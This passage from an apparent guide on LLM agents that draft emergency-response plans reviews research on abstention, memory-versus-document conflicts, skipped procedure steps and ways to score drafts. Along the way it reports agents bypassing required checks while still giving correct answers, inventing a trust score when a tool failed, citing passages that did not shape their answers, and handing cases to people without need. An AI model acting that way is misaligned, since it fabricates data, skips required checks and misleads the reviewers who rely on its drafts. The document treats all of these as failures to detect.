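Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, added a way for the system to hold back. The model again proposes several actions and predicts the time remaining after each one, measured in further actions. The system then calculates a consistency score:

λ = exp(−(β/N) · Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

N is the number of candidates, Tᵢ is the predicted time remaining after candidate i, T̄ is the average prediction, and β controls how quickly disagreement lowers the score. A score of 1 means the predictions are identical. If the score is above a threshold γ, the system selects the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and seeks feedback on that action, either from an expert or from a test on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. The system adds the feedback to the prompt,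 and the model proposes new candidates.

The experiments used three candidates, with β and γ both set to 0.9. Hammar and colleagues give an example of similar predictions, with 10 for isolating a database server, 12 for blocking an internet address and 11 for updating the firewall. With those settings, the score is 0.548, which is below γ, so the system would abstain even though the predictions are similar. If the predictions were whole numbers, all three would have to be identical to pass.

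To choose γ, they collected 100 sets of candidates in which the selected action was known to be hallucinated. With the n consistency scores in ascending order, γ is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉, where κ is the limit on the share of hallucinated actions that get through. With 100 sets and a limit of 5%, γ is the 96th score. The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are independent and come from the same distribution, which a new kind of attack could violate.

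The bound means that at most 5% of hallucinated actions are approved, but more than 5% of approved actions could still be hallucinated. Suppose the model's first choice would be hallucinated in 200 of 1,000 decisions. The bound allows about ten of these through. If only 90 of the 800 sound choices also passed, one in ten approved actions would be hallucinated. The bound also applies to a single check, whereas the system keeps proposing candidates until a set passes, which gives a bad action more than one chance to be approved.

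A further result bounds regret, the total shortfall from not choosing the best action over K rounds of feedback. Regret is at most C√(|A| K ln K), where A is the set of possible actions and C is a constant. The bound assumes that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the information so far, and that feedback is an unbiased numerical measure of progress. The experiments instead used written explanations of why an action would or would not work.

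Both systems were tested on 25 incidents from the same four public datasets. The "recovery time" in the table counts actions, not minutes, and an action with unnecessary steps counts as two.

| System | Average recovery time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 |
| Fine-tuning, retrieval and lookahead (2025) | 13.46 |
| The 2025 system without retrieval | 14.68 |
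| The 2025 system without lookahead | 20.87 |
| The 2025 system without fine-tuning | 25.68 |
| Consistency checks and feedback (2026) | 12.02 |

Fine-tuning and lookahead mattered far more than retrieval, although retrieving a playbook might have had a different effect from retrieving threat intelligence. In the 2026 system, removing abstention raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 6%. The system requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. It outperformed the frontier models, which are now old, partly because it had more information than they did, since the feedback showed whether its proposed actions would work.

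Neither experiment tested whether the responses followed a playbook. Hammar and colleagues wrote the reference responses themselves, using standard incident-response procedures and the known details of each attack. They regard playbooks as slow to update and often too vague to carry out. Their system produces two or three pages of specific actions, while a playbook may be more than 40 pages long. These are fair reasons to use such a system alongside a playbook, but specific instructions can still break the playbook's rules.

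Agreement among the candidates would not reveal this. If all three candidates involved powering down an infected server that staff could have disconnected, contrary to CISA's ransomware checklist, their predictions would probably match and the score would be close to 1. A model that has learned a mistake from many examples will make it consistently. The score can also be high when the actions differ, since three incompatible actions can have the same predicted recovery time.

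An agency could combine the methods by removing candidates that conflict with its plan records before comparing the rest. The playbook would then determine what responders must do, and lookahead would help choose how to do it where the playbook does not specify. The agency would need to add required actions that do not speed up recovery, such as reports, to the draft separately.

### Choosing a method

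An agency can make the choice for each part of a plan instead of the whole document:

1. **Estimate the cost of an error.** If a responder will read the draft and can easily correct it, a fixed form with source references is probably enough. If an error could injure someone or destroy evidence, put the conditions and order in code and require a person's approval. Software that will act on its own also needs a way to block forbidden actions as they are about to run.
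2. **Check how often the instruction changes.** A rule that has stayed the same for years is a good candidate for a workflow or a formula. If it changes every few months, keep it as a plan record and rely on approval for the dangerous actions, because an outdated workflow will enforce the old rule perfectly.
3. **Measure the time available.** Time the complete process, including repairs, feedback and approval, and compare it with the shortest deadline in the plan. In the chemical-plant simulation, the system took about 30 seconds to react to each task. Where seconds matter, use a workflow that someone has tested in advance. Lookahead and repeated feedback suit decisions that can wait, and they need an expert or a realistic test system to supply the feedback.
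4. **Try the loosest suitable method first.** Run it on incidents with known correct responses, and tighten control only over the parts that go wrong.
5. **Provide a way out.** When a case fits no branch or a draft keeps failing its checks, the system should show the responder the original plan and explain what failed. A responder who decides on a departure should be able to record it without having to choose a false answer to get past the form.

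For ransomware, code might decide whether to disconnect a device or power it down, since the rule is short and a mistake can destroy evidence. A fixed form would suit the notifications, whose contacts change often. The model could write the summary for managers freely, with the checklist and the incident report in its prompt.

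## How guidance is ignored, misapplied or misstructured

When a draft differs from the expert plan it was based on, the cause is rarely obvious from the draft alone. For example, a plan may say to power down an infected server only if staff cannot disconnect it. If the draft says to power down a server that staff could have disconnected, the model may have relied on its memory instead of the plan, guessed wrongly that staff could not disconnect the server, or used a record of the plan that left out the word "only".

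### When the model already has an answer

When a plan contradicts what a model learned in training, the outcome depends partly on whether the model has already committed to an answer.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured this with 450 trivia questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the model read the document and then the question. In the other, it first answered from memory, then received a message with the document, the same question and a note that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer.

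| Model | Document first | After its own answer | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

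Four of the five models followed the document less often once they had answered, especially on well-known facts. Gemini barely changed. DeepSeek V3's figures are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time.

Trivia questions differ greatly from response plans, so any lesson for planning is an inference. The obvious lesson is to retrieve the plan before drafting. An agent that drafts first and revises after fetching the plan is in the weaker position, as is a model that advises a responder before someone loads the plan. It is safer to start again with a fresh prompt that contains the plan and the incident report but not the earlier advice. The instructions most at risk are probably those that contradict common practice, because the model has seen the common version many times. The agency may have written its own plan because of those instructions.

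The two conditions differed in order, but also in that only one announced a disagreement. Still, the model's own earlier words seem to matter. When Jeripity Venkata only told the models, in a single message, what they had previously answered, GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%.

An explicit instruction had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A planning prompt should therefore state which source has priority. Jeripity Venkata tested this instruction only on models that had not yet answered, so it may not correct a draft that a model began from memory.

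*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a good reason not to rely too heavily on any single experiment of this kind. It tested 31 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters by giving them false statements about capital cities and other facts. Changing only the wording of the question, such as by starting it with "Of course", shifted the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points. An agency that rewrites its prompt should therefore repeat its tests, even if the new wording looks equivalent. Every model was also more likely to accept a false statement when a passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on it. If the same is true of plans, a model is more likely to follow an instruction that comes with an explanation.

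Sometimes the guidance never reaches the model. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-32B correctly identified the instructions it needed, but put the command to load them in the same message as its own notes. The software accepted only single commands, so it rejected the message, and the agent carried on without the instructions. Its output would look much like that of an agent that had read the instructions and ignored them. The only way to tell these cases apart is to check a log of what the prompt contained, so the system has to keep one.

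### Skipped steps and fading plans

An agent that carries out actions may read the plan once and then work for dozens of steps. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software faults. The runs used the models GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, repair the code and check the repair.

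Liu and colleagues compared eight settings. They tested the standard plan, no plan, a plan without the reproduction test and a plan without the final check. Two other plans each added a phase, one for running the project's existing tests and one for summarising the changes. Another plan put the repair before the reproduction test, and the eighth setting repeated the standard plan every five steps.

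Every model except Devstral-small tended to skip the reproduction test, even when the plan required it. GPT-5 mini skipped it mostly on easy faults and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. The two DeepSeek models often wrote the test before looking at the code.

All four models repaired fewer faults without the plan. The drop was especially large for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least, so a plan can help an agent that only partly follows it. Even without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini completed most of the standard phases, presumably because they had learned them in training. They also kept writing reproduction tests when the plan omitted that phase, although less often than with no plan. When the plan put the repair first, Devstral-small kept to its usual order. A run that matches the plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed it.

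All four models repaired more faults when the plan was repeated every five steps. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely, while the other three followed it about as closely as before. Liu and colleagues suggest that the original instructions lose influence as error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning accumulate in the prompt. A planning agent could sensibly repeat the remaining required actions before each new batch of work. Five steps worked for software repair, but an agency would have to find its own interval.

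Leaving a phase out of the plan did more harm overall than providing no plan, though the effect varied considerably between models. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the final check, while DeepSeek-V3 lost little. DeepSeek-R1's performance fell the most, but part of the drop was unrelated to planning. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote commands in the wrong format, and the software eventually stopped.

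Still, the result suggests that partial retrieval is risky. If a model receives five of a procedure's six records, nothing indicates that one is missing, and the model may stop searching for it. A system can reduce this risk by retrieving whole procedures and labelling each record with its number and the total, such as "record 5 of 6", so that a gap is visible.

The plan itself sometimes caused the failure. Depending on the model, the agent repaired between 11 and 34 faults without a plan that it failed to repair with one. Much of this was chance, and repeated runs reduced the range to between 4 and 16. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing the code to pass that test.

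Agents skip steps more often than they perform them in the wrong order. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks agents' actions against written policies in six domains. Missing actions or missing reference points accounted for 76% of the failed checks. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through 73 simulated emergencies in two light aircraft. In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved every critical goal, such as restarting the engine, but left other required settings undone.

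The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs but succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of tasks. Models left out steps that they had carried out in another run of the same task, so lack of knowledge cannot explain every omission. Yuan and colleagues did not give the models the emergency procedures from the aircraft handbooks, so a model with those procedures in its prompt might do better. Reviewers should still look hardest at the steps after the main danger has passed, such as notifications, reports and the return to normal settings, and they should not approve a system on the basis of one successful run.

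### Right answers without the required work

An agent can ignore its instructions and still reach the correct result. *One Step at a Time* gives the clearest figures, from 15,475 trials of four open-weight models on industrial procedures. In a procedure for the kind of checks banks make on business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs in which the agent bypassed the prescribed checks. The figure for Kimi K2.5, the strongest model, was 48%.

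That procedure was an extreme case, since such answers made up only 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials across the 12 procedures in the main analysis. The researchers counted an agent as having followed the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools, in any order, so the true number of incomplete runs must be higher than this test detected.

Clearer instructions made this problem worse. The researchers rewrote the procedures with words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD", named the tool for each step, and spelled out thresholds and unusual cases. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of its correct answers that it reached by bypassing the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. The rules had become clear enough for the model to work out the likely answer without doing the checks. Adding only the capitalised words made almost no difference to the success rate.

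Releasing one step at a time reduced bypassed procedures to 0.2% or 0.3% of trials. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy, while the small one, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 points on answers backed by the procedure. Some runs still left out expected tools. When the researchers counted only runs that used all of them, GLM 5 fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. An agency that needs proof of a check, such as verifying an address, should therefore look for the result in the log rather than rely on a statement in the draft that someone did it.

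Citations have the same weakness. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that a model can produce an answer from its training, then search the retrieved passages for one that fits and cite it. The citation is then correct even though the passage had no effect on the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation "faithful" only if the cited document influenced the statement, which a reader cannot tell from the text alone.

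A relevant answer can still have poor citations. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest automatic score for relevance, 0.756, but scored 0.417 for the faithfulness of its citations. That comparison covered only 47 questions about scientific literature.

### The altered-plan test

To find out whether a draft depends on the plan, an agency can change one detail in a test copy and see whether the draft changes too. The detail should be harmless, and the test copy must never reach the live system. For the dengue record, the test could work like this:

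1. Choose a detail that the model might supply from memory. The 24-hour deadline for the investigation is a good candidate, because 24 hours is a common deadline.
2. Change it to something different but believable, such as 20 hours, everywhere it appears in the test copy. Remove any older copies and summaries from the test collection.
3. Run the same incident several times with the original and several times with the altered copy. The repeated runs with the original show how much drafts vary anyway.
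4. Compare the deadlines in the drafts.

If the deadline in the drafts changes from 24 hours to 20, the agent took it from the plan. If the drafts still say 24, the agent used its memory or found an old copy, and the prompt log will show which. If they give no deadline, the agent omitted it.

The new detail has to be believable, because a model may be right to reject an unrealistic one, such as a two-minute deadline for a field investigation. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, some of the false answers that Llama 4 Maverick rejected were absurd, including one that named an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

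One changed deadline says little about the rest of the plan, so the agency should alter details throughout it, including some near the end and some that depart from common practice. If the agent follows all n altered details, the highest failure rate p still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 details, p is about 9.5%. For five, it is 45%, which is too high to be reassuring. The calculation assumes that the agent's successes are independent and that the chosen details are typical of the plan.

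The test also has to check the model itself. If ordinary code copies deadlines from the records into the draft, changing a deadline tests only the code, so the agency should change something the model has to act on. For example, if a rule calls for an action for patients aged 60 or over, the test copy could raise the threshold to 65. The draft for a patient aged 62 should then omit the action. A model that merely copies numbers could repeat the new threshold and still include the action for that patient.

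### When the agent misjudges what applies

Even an agent that retrieves the right plan can fail to notice that an instruction applies, or follow the wrong branch.

The largest study of this gap concerns medicine. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each one, a model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies the recommendation to a patient. The researchers then tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 on two tasks. In the recognition task, a model read the conversation and identified the recommendation. In the adherence task, the conversation stopped just before the clinician's advice, and the model wrote the next reply. Another language model compared the results with the guideline.

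The highest adherence rate, 63.18% for GPT-5, was below the lowest recognition rate, 71.13% for Baichuan-M2-32B. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the most recommendations, 89.62%, but followed only 50.01%. Tan and colleagues looked separately at 6,632 recommendations where an omission, delay or mistake could quickly cause severe harm. Every model recognised these more often than the full set but followed them less often.

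Recognition was the easier task because the conversation already contained the advice. The adherence score may also be too low for a model that first asked a sensible question or gave different but sound advice. But the judging model occasionally scored adherence too high, counting a general mention of immunotherapy as following a recommendation for one particular drug.

The models did not have the guidelines in their prompts, so the benchmark tests what they know rather than how they use retrieved text. Retrieval would at least help them name the source, since they gave the right guideline title for at most 29.68% of the recommendations. It might help less with adherence, since the models often failed to apply advice they could recognise.

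*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that do have the procedure. It has 1,811 tasks, created from ten realistic industrial procedures that a language model and human experts helped write. Two agent designs, both running Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 27% and 48% of the tasks correctly. *One Step at a Time* reports higher scores for later models, 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is the newer of the two, so a newer model is not always better at following procedures.

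One procedure for moderating online content requires a trust score for the user, which helps determine whether to remove a post or ban the person. When the tool that calculates the score failed, the agent sometimes made up a number between 0 and 100. It could then apply the rule correctly but base its decision on the invented score. An agent following an emergency plan would make a similar mistake if it could not read the river gauge and assumed a typical level.

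The agents did not do noticeably better on procedures that experts rated as simple. The correlations between difficulty and success were only 0.12 and 0.19. Ten procedures are too few to be sure, but an agency should still test the parts of its plan that look easy. Some low scores may also be unfair to the agents. *One Step at a Time* found a bug in the public release that made a barcode check return wrong results, so an agent that followed the warehouse procedure correctly would get 41% of the cases wrong.

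Agents also choose the wrong branch by handing over to a person too soon. In the three customer-service domains of *MANTRA*, the most common forbidden action was transferring the customer to a person when, under the policy, the agent should have handled the request. In an emergency, needless escalation takes up the time of the few people who can make decisions, yet it is easy to excuse because it sounds cautious.

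*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026) surveys the decision tools available to police officers who respond to a cyberattack before any specialist does. In a small test, Sleeba C and Nath asked DeepSeek five versions of one yes-or-no question, whether to turn off a computer that might have ransomware. Three replies advised turning it off and two advised against it. The reference answer was not to shut it down immediately, because doing so may destroy evidence and encryption keys held in memory.

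Five questions put to one model without a plan cannot measure reliability, but they do show how a model guesses when a fact is missing. Under CISA's ransomware checklist, the answer depends on whether staff can disconnect the computer from the network. None of the five questions included that fact, so a good reply would have asked for it. Sleeba C and Nath also point out that some agencies recommend immediate shutdown to stop the spread, while others recommend isolation first. A model that has learned both recommendations can give either one, depending on how the question is worded, so the prompt needs to include the rule that binds this police force.

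Reviewers can spot misapplied guidance by looking for actions without a stated reason. If a draft contains only "power down the server", a reviewer has nothing to check. Adding "because staff report that they cannot disconnect it" gives the reviewer a claim to verify. For each conditional action, the agent should state the deciding fact and its source. If it has no source, it should write "unknown" and ask.

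An agency can test whether an agent uses the facts of an incident by keeping the response plan the same and giving the agent two reports that differ only in one deciding fact, such as whether the server is still connected to a network that staff can switch off. Only the actions that depend on that fact should change. If nothing changes, the agent did not use the fact. The agency can also reword a report without changing any facts, which should leave the actions the same. The reworded report should use the language of people who are not specialists.

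### When actions lose their connections

A draft can contain every action from the right plan and still be dangerous if the connections between the actions are wrong. The examples below are invented, and each draft reads well enough to pass a quick review.

A condition disappears most easily when a model shortens a sentence:

- Plan: Close the Mill Road underpass if the river gauge passes 4 metres.
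- Draft: Close the Mill Road underpass.

At 3 metres, the draft closes a road that people may need to get out. A dropped condition like this shows up as an unconditional order where the plan has "if", "unless" or "only". Putting the condition at the start of the instruction helps, because a model that shortens a sentence is perhaps less likely to cut its opening words. Keeping the condition in its own field is safer.

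An agent can also ignore a plan's fallback steps when a main step fails. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* describes a second case, in which Qwen3-32B loaded the right instructions for turning an essay into an audiobook. The first step failed because a file was missing. The agent treated the main sequence as a fixed script and never used the fallback steps in the instructions. Tests should therefore include a step that fails, such as a phone call that nobody answers, to check whether the agent moves to the alternative.

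Reversing two actions leaves all the words in place:

- Plan: Test the air for gas, then switch on the ventilation fans.
- Draft: Switch on the ventilation fans, then test the air for gas.

If an agent turns on a fan before testing for gas, a spark from the fan could ignite the gas. *PRISM* (2026), which classifies the failures of 35 business agents, gives a milder example of an agent that asks customers why they want to cancel before checking whether they are eligible to. It also describes agents that skip straight to the last step, which can look efficient. The remedy is to record what each action depends on and have code put the actions in order. Step numbers alone are less reliable, because a model that rearranges the actions will usually renumber them too.

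Responsibilities can change places in the same way:

- Plan: The hospital informs the family, and the police inform the coroner.
- Draft: The police inform the family, and the hospital informs the coroner.

Each organisation now has a plausible job and may do it without complaint. The studies of software agents give little evidence of how often this happens, because a single agent carries out every step in those studies. Planners can check for it by sorting the draft by responsible party and sending each organisation its own list. A coroner's office that expects a call from the police will notice the mistake sooner than a reviewer who reads the whole plan.

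Text similarity is a poor way to catch reversals and swaps. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how two standard embedding models represented paraphrases and contradictions of 5,000 facts. The smaller model mixed paraphrases with contradictions, and the larger one separated them only partly. A draft that gives the opposite instruction in nearly the same words could therefore score as a close match.

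Merging happens when the prompt contains more than one plan:

- Plans: In a flood, open the sports hall as a shelter. In a chemical leak, turn off the shelter's ventilation.
- Draft for a flood: Open the sports hall as a shelter and turn off its ventilation.

Each half of this draft has a source passage, so a check that each action appears somewhere in the collection would pass it, even though following it would leave people in a crowded hall without fresh air. Irrelevant material alongside relevant material is known to mislead agents. In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi and colleagues gave the agent 25 tools for the video classification procedure, though each task needed only five. The agent called at least one wrong tool in every run.

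Newer models should be better at ignoring irrelevant material, but it is safer to draft from one plan at a time, label each action with the plan it came from, and combine the lists afterwards. The labels make it easy to spot an action from the chemical plan in a flood response. That action may be correct if the flood has also damaged a chemical store, but the draft should include that reason.

### Tracing a faulty instruction to its cause

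When a reviewer finds a faulty instruction, comparing the text at each stage usually locates the fault. For the server that the draft wrongly orders staff to power down, the reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the original checklist with the plan record. If the record lacks "only if they cannot be disconnected", the fault lies in the conversion.
2. Read the log of the prompt. If the record is correct but never reached the prompt, the fault lies in the search or in the loading of the record.
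3. Read the reason in the draft. If the draft claims that staff cannot disconnect the server, and the incident report says otherwise or says nothing, the agent misjudged the condition.
4. If the draft gives no reason, run the altered-plan test on that instruction. A draft that stays the same suggests that the model is working from memory. A draft that changes but still omits the condition suggests that the model lost it while rewriting.

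Checking in this order saves work because the early steps only require comparing documents. Each of these steps may also reveal a fault that affects many drafts, while a misjudged condition may affect only one incident. There may be more than one fault, so the reviewer should rerun the incident after each repair.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored: the model drafts from memory | Typical advice replaces the agency's own rule, and altering the plan does not change the draft | Retrieve before drafting, give the plan priority in the prompt, discard earlier drafts |
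| Ignored: the plan never reached the prompt | The prompt log lacks the passage | Stop with an error when loading fails |
| Ignored: the plan fades or the agent skips steps | Later actions are missing, or a correct result has no record of the required check | Repeat the remaining actions at intervals, require the result of each check |
| Misapplied: wrong plan | The stated incident type does not fit the report | Improve the search, show the classification at the top of the draft |
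| Misapplied: wrong branch | A conditional action has no supporting fact, or the advice changes when only the wording does | Require the deciding fact and its source, ask when it is missing |
| Misstructured: lost condition | An unconditional order where the plan has "if", "unless" or "only" | Keep the condition in its own field, test with a step that fails |
| Misstructured: reversed order | An action comes before something it depends on | Record dependencies and let code order the actions |
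| Misstructured: swapped responsibilities | An organisation does not recognise a task as its own | Tie each action to its responsible party, send each party its own list |
| Misstructured: merged plans | An action comes from a plan whose trigger condition is not met | Draft from one plan at a time and label every action with its plan |

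## Scoring a drafted plan against its source

A reviewer with one draft can list its faults and correct them, but an agency has to compare many drafts to know whether its agent is improving or whether a new model is safe to adopt. That comparison needs a scoring procedure that different people would apply in the same way. The score measures only how faithfully a draft follows its source, not whether the plan suits the incident or would succeed.

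### The scoring procedure

1. **List the required actions before opening the draft.** Someone who knows the plan reads the incident report and the original plan, then writes down every action the plan requires for this incident. Each entry includes the responsible party, the time limit, the condition and anything that must happen first. A scorer who has already read a fluent draft may produce a list that resembles it.
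2. **Mark the critical actions.** This also happens before anyone sees the draft, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a missing action was unimportant.
3. **Split the draft into single actions.** "Sample mosquitoes and spray the area" becomes two entries.
4. **Match the actions one to one.** Each required action can match at most one action in the draft, and each action in the draft can match at most one required action.
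5. **Compare the fields.** For each match, check the responsible party, time limit and condition separately.
6. **Check the order,** but only where the plan requires one.
7. **List what is left over.** Required actions without a match are omissions. Some of the draft's unmatched actions will be unsupported, while the plan may prescribe others under a condition that this incident does not meet. These belong on separate lists because they need different repairs.

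One-to-one matching prevents a vague instruction from earning credit twice. If a line in the draft reads "deal with the mosquitoes", the scorer can match it to sampling or to spraying, but not to both. Splitting the draft first also helps reveal actions lost when steps are merged. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to merge steps in existing procedures. One merged version still included the instruction to print a shipping label, but not the one to send the parcel.

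For a long plan, software can propose the matches. *RobustFlow* (2025) describes a method that measures the similarity of every possible pair, discards the weak pairs and chooses the one-to-one set with the highest total similarity. A person should still confirm the matches, since two opposite instructions can have nearly the same wording.

### Measures from the study of coding agents

Liu and colleagues needed a similar score for their software-repair agents, whose standard plan had four phases. They defined three measures and combined them:

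- **Phase compliance** = required phases that appear in the run / all required phases
- **Order compliance** = length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence / all required phases
- **Phase fidelity** = all required phases / (all required phases + other phases that appear)
- **Overall compliance** = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

The longest correctly ordered subsequence is the largest set of required phases that the agent carried out in the plan's order, ignoring anything in between. Agents may return to a phase, so only its first appearance counts. In one run, the plan was to read the relevant code, write a test, change the code and check the repair. The agent wrote a test at step 1, first read the code at step 5, changed it at step 8 and checked the repair at step 10. The test, the change and the check are in the right order, so order compliance is 3/4,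 or 0.75.

The overall score is a geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when one of the three measures is very low. Agents with opposite faults can still get similar scores. When the plan left out the reproduction test, successful runs averaged 0.80 overall with Devstral-small and 0.77 with DeepSeek-V3. Devstral-small completed all the required phases in order but added others, so its phase fidelity was only 0.53. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing, with a phase fidelity of 0.98, but covered only 67% of the required phases. These faults need different corrections, so an agency should report all three measures as well as the mean.

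Liu and colleagues counted each type of extra phase once, however often it appeared. An agency can adapt this method to response plans by scoring actions instead of phases, but it should count every unsupported action separately. Counting each type only once would understate the errors in a draft with ten invented instructions.

### A dengue draft, action by action

This example is invented, but several of its actions and deadlines come from the dengue case that Mao and colleagues describe. A student has confirmed dengue at response level B, and the plan requires eight actions in this order.

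| Required action | Responsible party | Time | In the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the patient from mosquitoes | Hospital | At once | Missing |
| 2. Send an investigation team | District CDC | Within 2 hours | Correct |
| 3. Investigate the case | Municipal institute and district CDC | Within 24 hours | Assigned to the district CDC alone |
| 4. Mark out the risk areas | Municipal and district CDCs | Within 24 hours | Correct |
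| 5. Sample mosquitoes in those areas | District CDC | Within 48 hours | Correct |
| 6. Spray and clear breeding sites | District CDC | Within 3 days | Deadline of 7 days, placed before sampling |
| 7. Test the samples for the virus | Municipal CDC laboratory | Within 24 hours of sampling | Correct |
| 8. Observe people exposed in the same places | Community health centre | For 14 days | Correct |

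The draft has nine actions. Seven match the plan, and the other two are unsupported: closing the student's university and checking temperatures at the railway station. Six of the seven matches are in the right order, since spraying comes too early. The scores are:

- phase compliance: 7/8 = 0.875
- order compliance: 6/8 = 0.75
- phase fidelity: 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80
- overall compliance: (0.875 × 0.75 × 0.80)^(1/3) = 0.81

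The plan scores 0.81 overall, even though only five of the eight required actions are fully right. The wrong deadline and the wrong responsible party do not affect any of the formulas, so correcting both would leave the score at 0.81. An agency therefore also needs the share of required actions that are in the right place with every field correct, which here is 5/8, or 62.5%.

The missing isolation action lowers both phase compliance and order compliance, because both formulas divide by all eight required actions. Even if the seven matches were in perfect order, order compliance would be 0.875. An agency that wants to measure order separately can compare pairs of matched actions. The seven matches form 21 pairs, and only the sampling and spraying pair is reversed, so 95% are in the right order.

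The formula for order compliance also treats the plan as a single sequence. In a real plan, a hospital could isolate the patient while the district sends its team, so a draft should score the same whichever action it lists first. The scorer can check only the pairs of actions whose order the plan fixes, or compare the draft with every permitted order and keep the best score.

### A pass-or-fail line for critical actions

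Until the hospital isolates the student, mosquitoes can bite them and carry the virus to other people. Yet omitting isolation lowers the score by the same amount as omitting the observation of exposed contacts. If this were the draft's only fault, its overall score would be 0.91. In a plan with 20 required actions, one missing action would leave a score of 0.97, so omitting an essential action lowers the score less as the plan gets longer.

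A draft that leaves out a critical action should fail, whatever its other scores. So should a draft with an error that has the same effect, such as assigning isolation to an organisation that cannot do it or setting the deadline for next week. Dangerous additions, such as an unsupported instruction to shut down an infected server, should also fail a draft.

The plan's owner is the best person to decide which actions are critical. A useful test is whether omitting an action could kill or seriously injure someone, destroy something irreplaceable, break a legal duty or make later actions impossible. If the owner marks almost everything as critical, nearly every draft will fail, and the pass/fail result will no longer separate bad drafts from tolerable ones.

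An average over many drafts cannot replace this line, because it can hide poorer results on the most dangerous actions, as the clinical benchmark by Tan and colleagues showed. An agency should report the number of drafts with a critical failure first, then the average scores.

### A perfect quality score for the wrong procedure

Lin and colleagues reported a quality score of 1.00, the maximum, for SOPRAG's answers about data-centre procedures. On the same questions, SOPRAG ranked the right procedure first only 40% of the time.

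Both figures can be correct because the quality score did not test whether the system had chosen the right procedure. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o give each answer a 1 or a 0 on four points and average them:

- whether it provides step-by-step instructions
- whether it is precise and specific
- whether it is concise
- whether it is clear and easy to understand

The judge's instructions include alignment with the source procedure only in brackets after the point about precision. None of the four points covers missing steps, the order of steps or whether the procedure applies to the question. A clear, complete plan for chikungunya would earn full marks even if the reported disease were dengue.

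SOPRAG drafts its answer from the procedure it selects as the best match. If the quality score covered all 250 data-centre questions, about 150 answers probably came from a procedure other than the one the question was based on. Some of those procedures may have been good enough, since industrial procedures overlap, but the score does not show whether they were. Lin and colleagues call the answers "directly executable" but do not report that anyone carried one out.

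Their other results also suggest that good presentation raises the quality score. On the data-centre questions, SOPRAG scored only 0.77 for faithfulness, which measures how far the retrieved text supports the answer. On the liquid-cooling questions, the competing system HippoRAG 2 was more faithful than SOPRAG (0.90 against 0.82) but had a far lower quality score (0.62 against 0.99).

### Support, completeness and conditions

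A draft can also have sound evidence for nearly every step and still be a poor plan. Khondaker, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DRFLOW* with office tasks, such as requesting a new member of staff. Agents had to work out the general procedure from company documents, then use the person's own emails, chats and files to decide which branches applied. The table shows the average results for the researchers' own agent, run with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

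| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Matched steps in the right relative order | 91% |
| Draft steps that the cited evidence supports | 88% |
| Required steps that appear in the draft | 69% |
| Draft steps that match a required step | 52% |
| Conditions resolved with the right personal evidence | 38% |

The agent left out almost a third of the required steps and settled most conditions wrongly or without the right evidence, though someone who saw only the first two rows would think it was nearly ready for use. The choice of measure also changes which model looks best. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best-supported steps, while GPT-5.2 had the best balance between including required steps and avoiding others.

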